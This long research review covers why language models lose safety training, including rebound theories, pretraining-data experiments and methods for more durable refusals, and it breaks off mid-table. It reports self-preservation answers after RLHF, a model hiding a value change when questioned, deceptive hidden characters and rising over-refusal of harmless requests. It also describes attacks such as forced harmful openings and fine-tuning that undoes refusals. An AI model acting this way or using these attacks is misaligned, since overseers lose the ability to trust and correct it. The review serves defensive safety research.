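- Rules tend to appear near violations of them. A forum with a rule against discussing pink elephants has probably had users who discussed pink elephants.
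- Describing a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little. Once training has specified a polite and honest character, a rude and dishonest one is only a few changes away.
- Stories usually pair a hero with an opponent who has the opposite traits.

These reasons explain why an opposite might be close by, but they don't clearly explain why models would be easier to push toward harm than away from it. Reversing a villain's traits takes as little information as reversing a hero's, and a story that introduces the villain first also leads readers to expect a hero.

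Another step in the argument does supply an asymmetry. A bad character can behave well for a long time, whereas a good one seldom behaves badly. Bad behaviour is therefore strong evidence about a character, and good behaviour is weak evidence. Suppose that a good character is rude in 0.1% of lines and a hidden bad one in 10%:

| Next line | Good character | Hidden bad character | Odds of the bad character |
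|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.1% | 10% | Multiplied by 100 |
| Polite | 99.9% | 90% | Multiplied by 0.90 |

It takes about 44 polite lines to offset one rude line, because log 100 is 4.61 and each polite line takes away only 0.104.

Now the two KL divergences differ. A typical line from the bad character shifts the log-odds toward that character by 0.37, and a typical line from the good one shifts them back by 0.10. An attacker can shift the odds much more per line by writing only rude lines. If the bad character starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, two rude lines make it the likelier of the two, whereas the good character would need 67 polite lines to overcome the same odds.

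### Whether bad characters take over

Nardo goes further and conjectures that bad characters are *attractors*, states that a conversation tends to fall into and then stay in. Each new line may contain a slip that rules out the good character, but no line can rule out the bad one. Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will eventually turn bad.

A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the character might really be good, then each polite line makes a future slip less likely. Another commenter gave an example in which a good character always writes "A", a bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal chance, and the two are equally likely at the start. The chance of ever seeing a "B" then approaches but never exceeds 50%, because half of the time the character is good. Letting the conversation run longer reveals which character was there but doesn't make the bad one more likely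 on average.

A third commenter partly defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it eventually loses the early evidence of good behaviour. If it could read only the last ten letters in the example, the probability of the bad character could never fall below 1 in 1,025. A "B" would then appear sooner or later, and if the bad character stopped pretending at that point, the model would never recover. But this minimum probability shrinks very quickly as the context window grows, and with a window of 100 letters it is below 1 in 10³⁰.

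Nardo conceded that the commenters might be right about the mathematics and that "attractor" might be the wrong technical word. The revised claim was that the good character's share grows slowly and can shrink again, while the bad character's share can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there. Nardo also dropped the claim that a bad turn is inevitable, since a model can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word for ever.

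In another reply, Nardo suggested that training has already removed characters who misbehave at random, leaving only those who behave well until they meet a particular trigger. Polite lines would then be no evidence against a bad character. But such a character wouldn't misbehave by chance, so the model would turn bad only if someone supplied the trigger. This resembles the backdoors planted in *Sleeper Agents*, and it no longer explains why ordinary conversations go wrong.

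### Evidence for and against the Waluigi effect

The essay's main evidence is a collection of Bing conversations in which the chatbot became rude and never became polite again. This evidence is weak because people collected the conversations for the chatbot's bad behaviour, and they had little reason to save ones in which it was briefly rude and then recovered.

Later experiments suggest that one bad line doesn't permanently remove the good character. When Reani and colleagues ran 100-turn conversations, a sarcastic persona faded in two of the three models, even though the context contained many of those models' own sarcastic lines. Inserting the tokens that open an assistant's turn also made models refuse, even after hundreds of harmful tokens.

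The essay also argues that RLHF makes the problem worse, because a deceptive character gives the answers that human raters want and so survives training. It cites earlier experiments in which more RLHF made models more likely to say, for example, that they didn't want to be shut down. A commenter objected that training gives a deceptive character no advantage over an honest one that gives the same answers. This objection seems right, because surviving training explains how a hidden character could remain in a model but not why its share would grow.

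On this theory, the strength of the asymmetry also depends on the behaviour. It is strong for rudeness because rude people are often polite. It is weaker for compliance with harmful requests because a character willing to help with anything has little reason to refuse. Suppose that a safe assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests and an unsafe one refuses 5%. Compliance then multiplies the odds of the unsafe assistant by 95, and a refusal divides them by about 20. Roughly one and a half refusals therefore offset one compliant answer, whereas it takes 44 polite lines to offset one rude one. Models should then be far easier to push toward occasional nastiness than toward compliance, at least when the evidence comes from the model's earlier lines.

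### Elasticity and the compression theorem

Ji and colleagues look for the cause in the amount of training data. They call the pull toward a model's base behaviour *elasticity* and explain it by treating a language model as a text compressor. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likely tokens. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better therefore makes it better at compressing that text.

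The proof has three steps:

1. Write each dataset as a tree. Every path from the root is a possible response, and every branch carries the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size learns only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model learns more of them.
2. Combine the datasets into one tree. The share on each branch is now an average, weighted by the size of each dataset.
3. Take a very large dataset D₁ for pretraining, a much smaller D₂ for alignment and a tiny D₃ for later fine-tuning. Increase D₃ slightly and calculate how quickly the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes.

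The answer is

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of change for D₁

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, then further fine-tuning affects the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring barely stretches and the weak one stretches a lot. Here the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.

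The second step is the weakest, because it assumes that the model learns from all the data at once. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, and the most recent one has a much larger effect than its size suggests. If the pretraining data contained a million answers to some kind of request and the alignment data contained 10,000 refusals, a model of the combined data would refuse about 1% of the time. Real safety-trained models refuse almost always. The theorem therefore describes a model that safety training would hardly have changed.

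The proof also assumes that every dataset has the same heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. It makes no reference to harm, so if D₂ consisted of harmful examples, the model would lose its harmful behaviour just as quickly.

### Testing resistance

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. *Resistance* means that a model tends to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound* means that a fine-tuned model returns to it quickly.

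To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on a dataset in three equal parts, saving a version after each part. Each version then answered a new set of prompts. The researchers trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward), then compared the training losses. A lower loss means that the model fitted the answers more easily. This table compares the first and third versions, with the backward loss before the forward one:

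| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| Safe answers (BeaverTails) | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

The backward loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons. The pattern is too consistent to be chance, but many of the gaps are small. About half are 0.016 or less, and the smallest is 0.0002. On the safety data, seven of the nine gaps are below 6% of the forward loss. The other two, at about 16% and 17%, both come from Llama 3.

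Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because the two directions differ in both the model being trained and the text it learns from. Some text is easier for any model to predict, and earlier versions may have written more predictable answers. Later versions had also passed through the earlier state during their own training, and Huang and colleagues found that this alone speeds up a return to it.

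Most importantly, all three versions came from the same ordinary fine-tuning run. In the safety runs, every version had trained on safe answers, and in the Alpaca runs, neither direction involved harm. The test supports a pull toward earlier states of the model, but it can't show a pull toward harm. It shows a pull toward the base model only if the first version is a good substitute for the base model.

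### Testing rebound

The rebound experiments are more direct, because they train models one way and then the other. Models that had seen more safe examples lost their safe behaviour faster and ended up less safe than models that had seen fewer. The same happened with positive film reviews. A higher starting score could explain why these models fell further, but not why they ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had come close to their original behaviour.

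They then looked at two causes that the theory suggests, model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same happened with more pretraining. TinyLlama, a small open model, rebounded more strongly after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. An earlier set of TinyLlama versions, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend on film reviews.

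Elasticity predicts this, since a larger body of pretraining data should pull a model more strongly back toward its pretrained behavior. But larger and better-trained models may also learn more from each new example, in which case they would learn to produce the negative reviews or unsafe answers faster even without that pull. The slower decline later fits both explanations, because a model that has already learned the new data has little left to learn.

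Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second. This test separates a pull toward the base model from a pull toward bad behaviour. The models rebounded in this direction too, and larger models rebounded more strongly. Elasticity therefore favours harm only when the base model behaves more harmfully than the fine-tuned model, which is usually the case for harmful requests.

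### A rebound without pretraining

Huang and colleagues also found rebound in both directions, but their explanation doesn't depend on the pretraining data. In supervised fine-tuning, each update raises the probability of the tokens in the training data and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. The lowering depends only on the model's present state. In a simplified version of their theory, where learning about one token doesn't affect the others, it contributes

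rebound = (1 − p) N₋ − p N₊

where p is the probability of a safe answer, and a positive result pushes the model toward safety. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow the model's safe and unsafe answers are, by adding up the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. The sum is 1 if the next token is certain and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

When safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, the rebound is zero for a model that answers safely 50% of the time and equally strong on either side of that point. It pushes a model that is nearly always safe toward harm and one that is nearly always harmful toward safety.

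But refusals often use the same wording. Suppose every refusal starts with the same token, while harmful answers start with any of ten tokens. The rebound is then zero when only 9% of answers are safe, so it pushes any model with a higher share of safe answers toward harm. The training data also affects the model, and its effect can be stronger. The formula is also only a first approximation for small amounts of fine-tuning. Still, it identifies a source of real asymmetry that developers could change by training on more varied refusals. It also fits the finding that models lose safety faster when they learned it from repetitive data.

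Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model that rebounds returns to its original state. They trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, then reversed the training until its safety score matched the original. If the model had returned to its original state, it should have predicted the safe answers no better than before. Instead, the typical probability of each token in those answers was 35% after the longest safety training and 32% after the shortest, compared with 25% in a model that had never seen them. The safety training still affected the model's predictions after the score had returned to its original value, and longer training had a larger effect. The researchers note that this is compatible with elasticity, but that a pull toward the base model doesn't explain it.

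### Newer tests of elasticity

If elasticity explains the loss of safety, models that lose more safety should also end up closer to their base models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured both safety loss and closeness to the base model. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction dataset, selecting those with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random sample.

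| Model and examples | Attack success | KL divergence from base model | KL divergence from original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

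Both models were less safe when they were closer to the base model. This is better evidence for a pull toward pretraining than the resistance test is, because it includes the base model itself and the training data was harmless.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether the largest gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back toward the base model's. They used only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one set of weights in Qwen's last layer scored 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with mid-sized gradients. The gaps were smaller in Llama's last layer, at 0.104 against 0.102 in one set of weights and −0.029 against −0.033 in another. The negative scores mean that both groups pointed slightly away from the base model. The middle layers of both models showed no reliable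 difference. The researchers call this support preliminary.

They also noticed that many of the examples with large gradients had very short target answers, where the chat model would have written long ones. The damage may therefore come from an abrupt change of format, and the movement toward the base model may be a side effect.

Guo and colleagues found that a model trained with 10,000 extra refusals kept more of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data than a model trained with 256. This is harder to fit with the rebound experiments, in which Ji and colleagues found that more safety data made models lose their safety faster. But Guo and colleagues started with finished chat models and measured attack success at the end of fine-tuning, while Ji and colleagues started with base models, fine-tuned them on unsafe examples and tracked the decline during training.

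The compression theorem implies that a model trained on more alignment data should lose its alignment *less* quickly relative to what it learned in pretraining, because the extra data makes the ratio |D₁|/|D₂| smaller. This prediction is more consistent with Guo and colleagues than with the rebound experiments that were meant to support the theorem.

### What cleaner pretraining data should change

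The theories make different predictions about a model whose pretraining data contained much less harmful text. If elasticity is right, safety training should last longer in such a model, and further fine-tuning should move a harmful version of it back toward less harmful behavior.

The mixture theory predicts that making harmful text rarer would help much less against long prompts. Making it a thousand times rarer would add only 69 tokens to the attack in the earlier example, and the guarantee would fail only if the bad component disappeared completely.

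Under the Waluigi argument, the amount of harmful text matters less than the kind of story it appears in. Removing insults would do little good if the remaining text still had many pleasant characters who turn out to be villains. Adding stories about characters who behave badly and then reform should help, because one bad line would then be weaker evidence of a bad character.

Huang and colleagues' rebound formula has no term for pretraining data. It predicts that a model pretrained on cleaner data would still lose its refusals quickly if those refusals were all alike.

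## Experiments that change what models see in pretraining

If pretraining makes language models easy to push toward harm, changing the pretraining data should change how easy they are to push. Testing this usually means training models from scratch, which is expensive, so most experiments use models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

### Text about how AI behaves

Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and may then do so itself when a prompt identifies it as one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

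Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how text about AI in the training data affects models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, a stage developers call *midtraining*. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove most text about AI. They trained the rest on ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. In the main versions, these documents made up about 1% of the training text. In others, they appeared only near the end of training.

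Each test question offered two options, such as building a successor that shares the developers' goals or one that shares the AI's own. This table shows how often the models picked the misaligned option on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered. The last two columns show results for the same models after identical post-training. In the first of these, the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant", and in the second it also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

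| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, plain prompt | After, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

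The first column is close to a fair test of both directions, because the ordinary model started near 50% and the aligned and misaligned documents were similar in kind and quantity. The push toward safety was much stronger. Adding documents throughout training changed the log-odds by −2.1 for aligned text and +0.2 for misaligned text. When the documents were added at the end, the changes were −4.5 and +1.2.

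One likely reason is that the ordinary data already contained plenty of text about dangerous AI, so adding more taught the model little. The ordinary model's 45% may also reflect a weak preference rather than an even balance between good and bad behaviour, since guessing between two options gives 50% and the model often favoured an option because of its position.

Adding aligned text throughout training also helped on questions the text didn't cover. It cut misaligned choices on 1,503 such questions from 40% to 6%, while adding misaligned text made no difference.

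### What survives later training

Post-training reduced the benefit of aligned text but didn't remove it. With either prompt, the log-odds gap between the ordinary model and the one given aligned text throughout shrank from 2.1 to 1.6.

The model trained on misaligned text throughout pretraining unexpectedly became safer than the ordinary model after post-training, while the model trained on it only at the end of pretraining remained less safe than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so some of the effect could also be due to chance.

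The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. Elastic models should have moved back toward the rates they had before post-training, but these mostly stayed where they were. This counts against elasticity, but the test was gentle because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining. Earlier experiments suggest that fine-tuning does more damage when the new data differs abruptly from a model's previous training data.

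Pretraining on aligned text did not protect models from emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

Companies have also become interested in adding such documents after pretraining, because that is much cheaper than repeating pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models could then learn different values from the same fine-tuning, depending on which principles their documents described.

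Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can override values learned this way. They used larger models, including one with about 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose a crew for each voyage in an invented shipping business. Some models first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trade charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

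When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the one from its documents at least 90% of the time. But replacing just 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive changed this dramatically:

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

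The 164 examples had so much influence partly because they were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which motive to follow. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well.

Both motives were fragile, but the charter motive weakened more, by 4.1 in log-odds compared with 2.6 for profit. This apparent asymmetry in favour of the less principled behaviour may simply reflect that choosing the cheapest crew is one easy rule, while the charter has seven clauses. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, models that answered without written reasoning also ended up slightly favouring profit, whatever documents they had read.

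After the charter model stopped following the charter, it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when models saw data from SafeLM, an earlier project that had rewritten harmful web pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst ones into conversations that end in a refusal. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text.

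The experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. One model had the safety material from the start. The others began with text that a classifier had rated safe, and received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training, or never.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam instead develops ten continuations at once and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag.

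| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After instruction training | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After further training on mathematics | After about 20% | From the beginning |
| Against prompts optimised to break the model | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained without the safety material was the least safe, even though all its training text had been rated safe. Training on safe text alone evidently didn't teach it what to avoid.

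SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the model's ability to predict the tag, which improves with more training on tagged text. Probes support this, since they separated safe from harmful text best in models that had seen the tags from the start. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it understands language, but they didn't test this explanation.

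Models that started later also received less safety material, so timing and quantity changed together. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most safety material wasn't the safest under ordinary decoding. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every model received the same amount at different times.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design. Both models received the same safety post-training and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. SafeLM largely kept its safety after this fine-tuning, while the average success rate of attacks on SmolLM2 rose by 11.6 percentage points.

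SafeLM was also much less capable, averaging 27% on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The safety data may not fully explain this, since Sam and colleagues found almost no difference in ability between their own models, which differed only in when they received such data.

Shang and colleagues then used SafeLM as a teacher for SmolLM2. SmolLM2 generated its own responses to SafeLM's safety material, and training moved its prediction for each token closer to SafeLM's. After the same mathematics training, the success rate of attacks on SmolLM2 rose by only 5.0 points, and the model averaged 48% on the ability tests. A model can therefore gain much of this durability after ordinary pretraining, which suggests that the kind of training signal matters as well as its timing.

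A model that stays safe after harmless fine-tuning may still become unsafe when fine-tuned on harmful examples. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on such examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75%, similar to the rate for a model with standard pretraining.

One method inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The model learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop if the verdict is "unsafe". After harmful fine-tuning, attacks on this model succeeded only 7% of the time. But this required the developer to mix a few safety examples into the attacker's data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out, the rate was 79.5%.

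### Toxic data that makes toxicity easier to remove

Adding harmful text to pretraining data can sometimes make a model easier to improve. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

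Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of zero means that a concept has a direction to itself. At 0.8, moving the activations one unit along the toxicity direction also moves them 0.8 units along the direction of some other concept, in one sense or the other. Removing toxicity would then disturb that concept too.

In an artificial model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As the researchers added examples of it, its entanglement fell toward the average. They expected toxicity to behave the same way, since clean web text contains little of it. In the real models, probes detected toxic text more accurately when 25% of the training data came from forums than when none did. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but the number of highly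 accurate probes also grew.

The researchers then steered the models' activations away from toxicity. In this table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss suggests damage to its general ability.

| Method | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% forum data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
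| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model with forum data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every method. Strong steering damaged it more than it damaged the clean model. That damage doesn't explain its lower toxicity, because weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did far less damage.

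The benefit peaked at about 10% forum data. With more than that, the steered models became more toxic again. Preference training showed a similar pattern, with toxicity falling from 38.9 in the clean model to 27.5 with 10% forum data. Supervised fine-tuning barely benefited. Prompts optimised to cause harm succeeded against strongly steered models 38.5% of the time with forum data and 46% without, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance.

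In these experiments, the researchers pushed the models only away from toxicity. A clearer toxicity direction should also make it easier to increase toxicity, so the results show that the models became easier to steer, but not whether pushing them toward toxicity or away from it gained more. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the improved models further to see whether toxicity came back.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

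In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about harmful data. They removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, and the resulting models were unusually hard to make dangerous.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped the 8% to 9.5% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. For the last part of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the stricter filter would have dropped. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' knowledge of other subjects.

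The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers related to the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this much better than models with post-training safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards in the comparison.

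Researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, but an attacker who faces a filtered model also has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can already run 100 training steps can easily run 10,000. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the public research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

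The protection disappears when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models used about as readily as the ordinary model did. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

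### Why filtering helps in one case and hurts in another

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Writing an insult, for example, doesn't require specialist knowledge. They tested this on several versions of SafeLM and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than the unfiltered ones.

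Dombrowski and colleagues measured effective dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance, and changes to pretraining data affect these two factors differently. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* lowers accuracy on a dangerous subject without changing compliance. Adding documents about well-behaved AI changes what the model tends to do without changing its knowledge. Adding toxic forum text lowers neither accuracy nor compliance, but it gives the model a clearer representation of toxicity that later training can use.

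A developer can therefore pursue all three aims at once, as long as the filter is narrow. Removing specialist papers on biological threats needn't stop a model from recognising a harmful request, though removing every mention of harm might.

Even a narrow filter can fail if a model can work out the missing facts from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this with a small model and a set of invented drugs. They counted stating what a drug does as safe and naming a drug that causes a given injury as harmful. They removed every harmful statement from the model's pretraining data but kept the safe ones, including those about injuries.

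After this model was fine-tuned on harmless data, attacks on it still succeeded 43% of the time because it had learned to reverse the safe statements. Removing every mention of injuries brought the success rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss this large, perhaps because it is easier to infer the reverse of a simple statement than to infer real specialist knowledge from general text.

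### Small models and synthetic text

The largest models trained from scratch in these experiments have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Size can determine whether a method works. Baines and colleagues found that their documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose they tried, but the same approach worked at 12 billion and above. Elasticity predicts a stronger pull in larger models with more pretraining, so the stability that Tice and colleagues observed may not carry over to them.

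The synthetic documents also closely matched the tests. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each question they covered, and even the questions they held back came from the same language model and concerned similar risks. Adding fiction about kind and reliable AI characters instead worked much less well, although one collection contained 880 million tokens, more than the targeted documents used in midtraining.

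Baines and colleagues tested generalisation more strictly by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. Developers can't yet count on descriptions of good behaviour to make a model behave well in situations that nobody has thought to demonstrate.

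## Training meant to make safe behaviour harder to undo

Ordinary safety training can produce a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in a standard test but complies when the start of its response is forced, or after further training on a few examples. To make safe behaviour last, some researchers train models to refuse later in a response, which mainly helps against attacks that use prompts. Others try to improve *tamper resistance*, the degree to which safe behaviour survives deliberate changes to a model's weights.

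### Learning to recover from a harmful start

After measuring how shallow alignment is, Qi and colleagues tried to deepen it. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Ordinary safety training makes r more likely directly after the request x. They trained Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to raise

log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)

so that it would also refuse after writing k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k was zero, as in ordinary training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The examples that break off partway through a harmful answer supply the recoveries that ordinary safety data lacks. To keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, the researchers also trained it on everyday instructions with its own original answers, which had 80% of the weight in the loss.

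| Attack | Success before | Success after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | −3.2 |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | −3.3 |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% | −2.3 |
| Request includes text found by a search algorithm | 36.5% | 18.4% | −0.9 |

The training helped most against the attack it imitated. The forced openings in the test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the test doesn't show how much further the protection extends. The training made the model only slightly worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

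Some of the gain could come from the extra refusals alone, because half of the examples were ordinary refusals. But that seems unlikely to explain most of it. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the same number of ordinary refusals, it became no more resistant to later fine-tuning, although they didn't test forced openings.

### Teaching easy cases before hard ones

The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, from May 2026, changes the order of the safety data. It builds on DPO, which normally draws its pairs of safe and unsafe answers at random and penalises the model for moving too far from a *reference model*, a fixed copy of the model at the start of training. The new method has four steps:

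1. Give each request to the starting model, and measure how much closer its answer is in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. The closer it is to the safe answer, the easier the pair.
2. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three stages.
3. Begin each stage with its easiest pairs and gradually add the harder ones.
4. After each stage, replace the reference model with the current model, so that the next stage can move it further.

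The researchers started with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose refusals had already been removed. To see how deep the training went, they took unsafe answers and measured how much less likely each token had become:

suppression = log P(token, starting model) − log P(token, trained model)

Added up over the answer, the new method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as ordinary DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. This made a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely, compared with about 27 times less likely under ordinary DPO.

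The effect on behaviour was much smaller. On new harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%, a change of −1.0 in log-odds. The average success rate of five prompt attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Forcing a harmful opening still worked 29.1% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 41.6% after ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that even when the tokens of one harmful answer become very unlikely, the model can still write many others.

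Updating the reference model also lets the model being trained move further, which may account for some of the extra suppression, but it explains less of the improvement in behaviour. Training in stages with updated references but random order within each stage lowered harmful answers by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for gradually adding harder pairs in a single stage and 13.6 for the full method.

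Scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about three points, and the models still refused almost no harmless requests. The main experiments didn't include fine-tuning attacks, so they don't show whether deeper suppression makes refusal harder to train away.

### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, deals with attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. It has the model make an explicit decision near the start of its response, instead of extending safety training through the whole response. At each turn the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply.

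Reinforcement learning trains the decision in the last turn of each conversation, where the harmful request finally appears. In one version, the model gets a reward if its decision matches the conversation's known label and a reply follows. Without the second condition, the model could get the reward by writing "refuse" and never answering. This version needs no judge model, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the training.

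The table compares the original models with the ones trained this way. The last column shows how often they refused harmless requests in XSB, a test of excessive refusal.

| Model | Safe answers, five multi-turn tests | Safe answers, human-written attacks only | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
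| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
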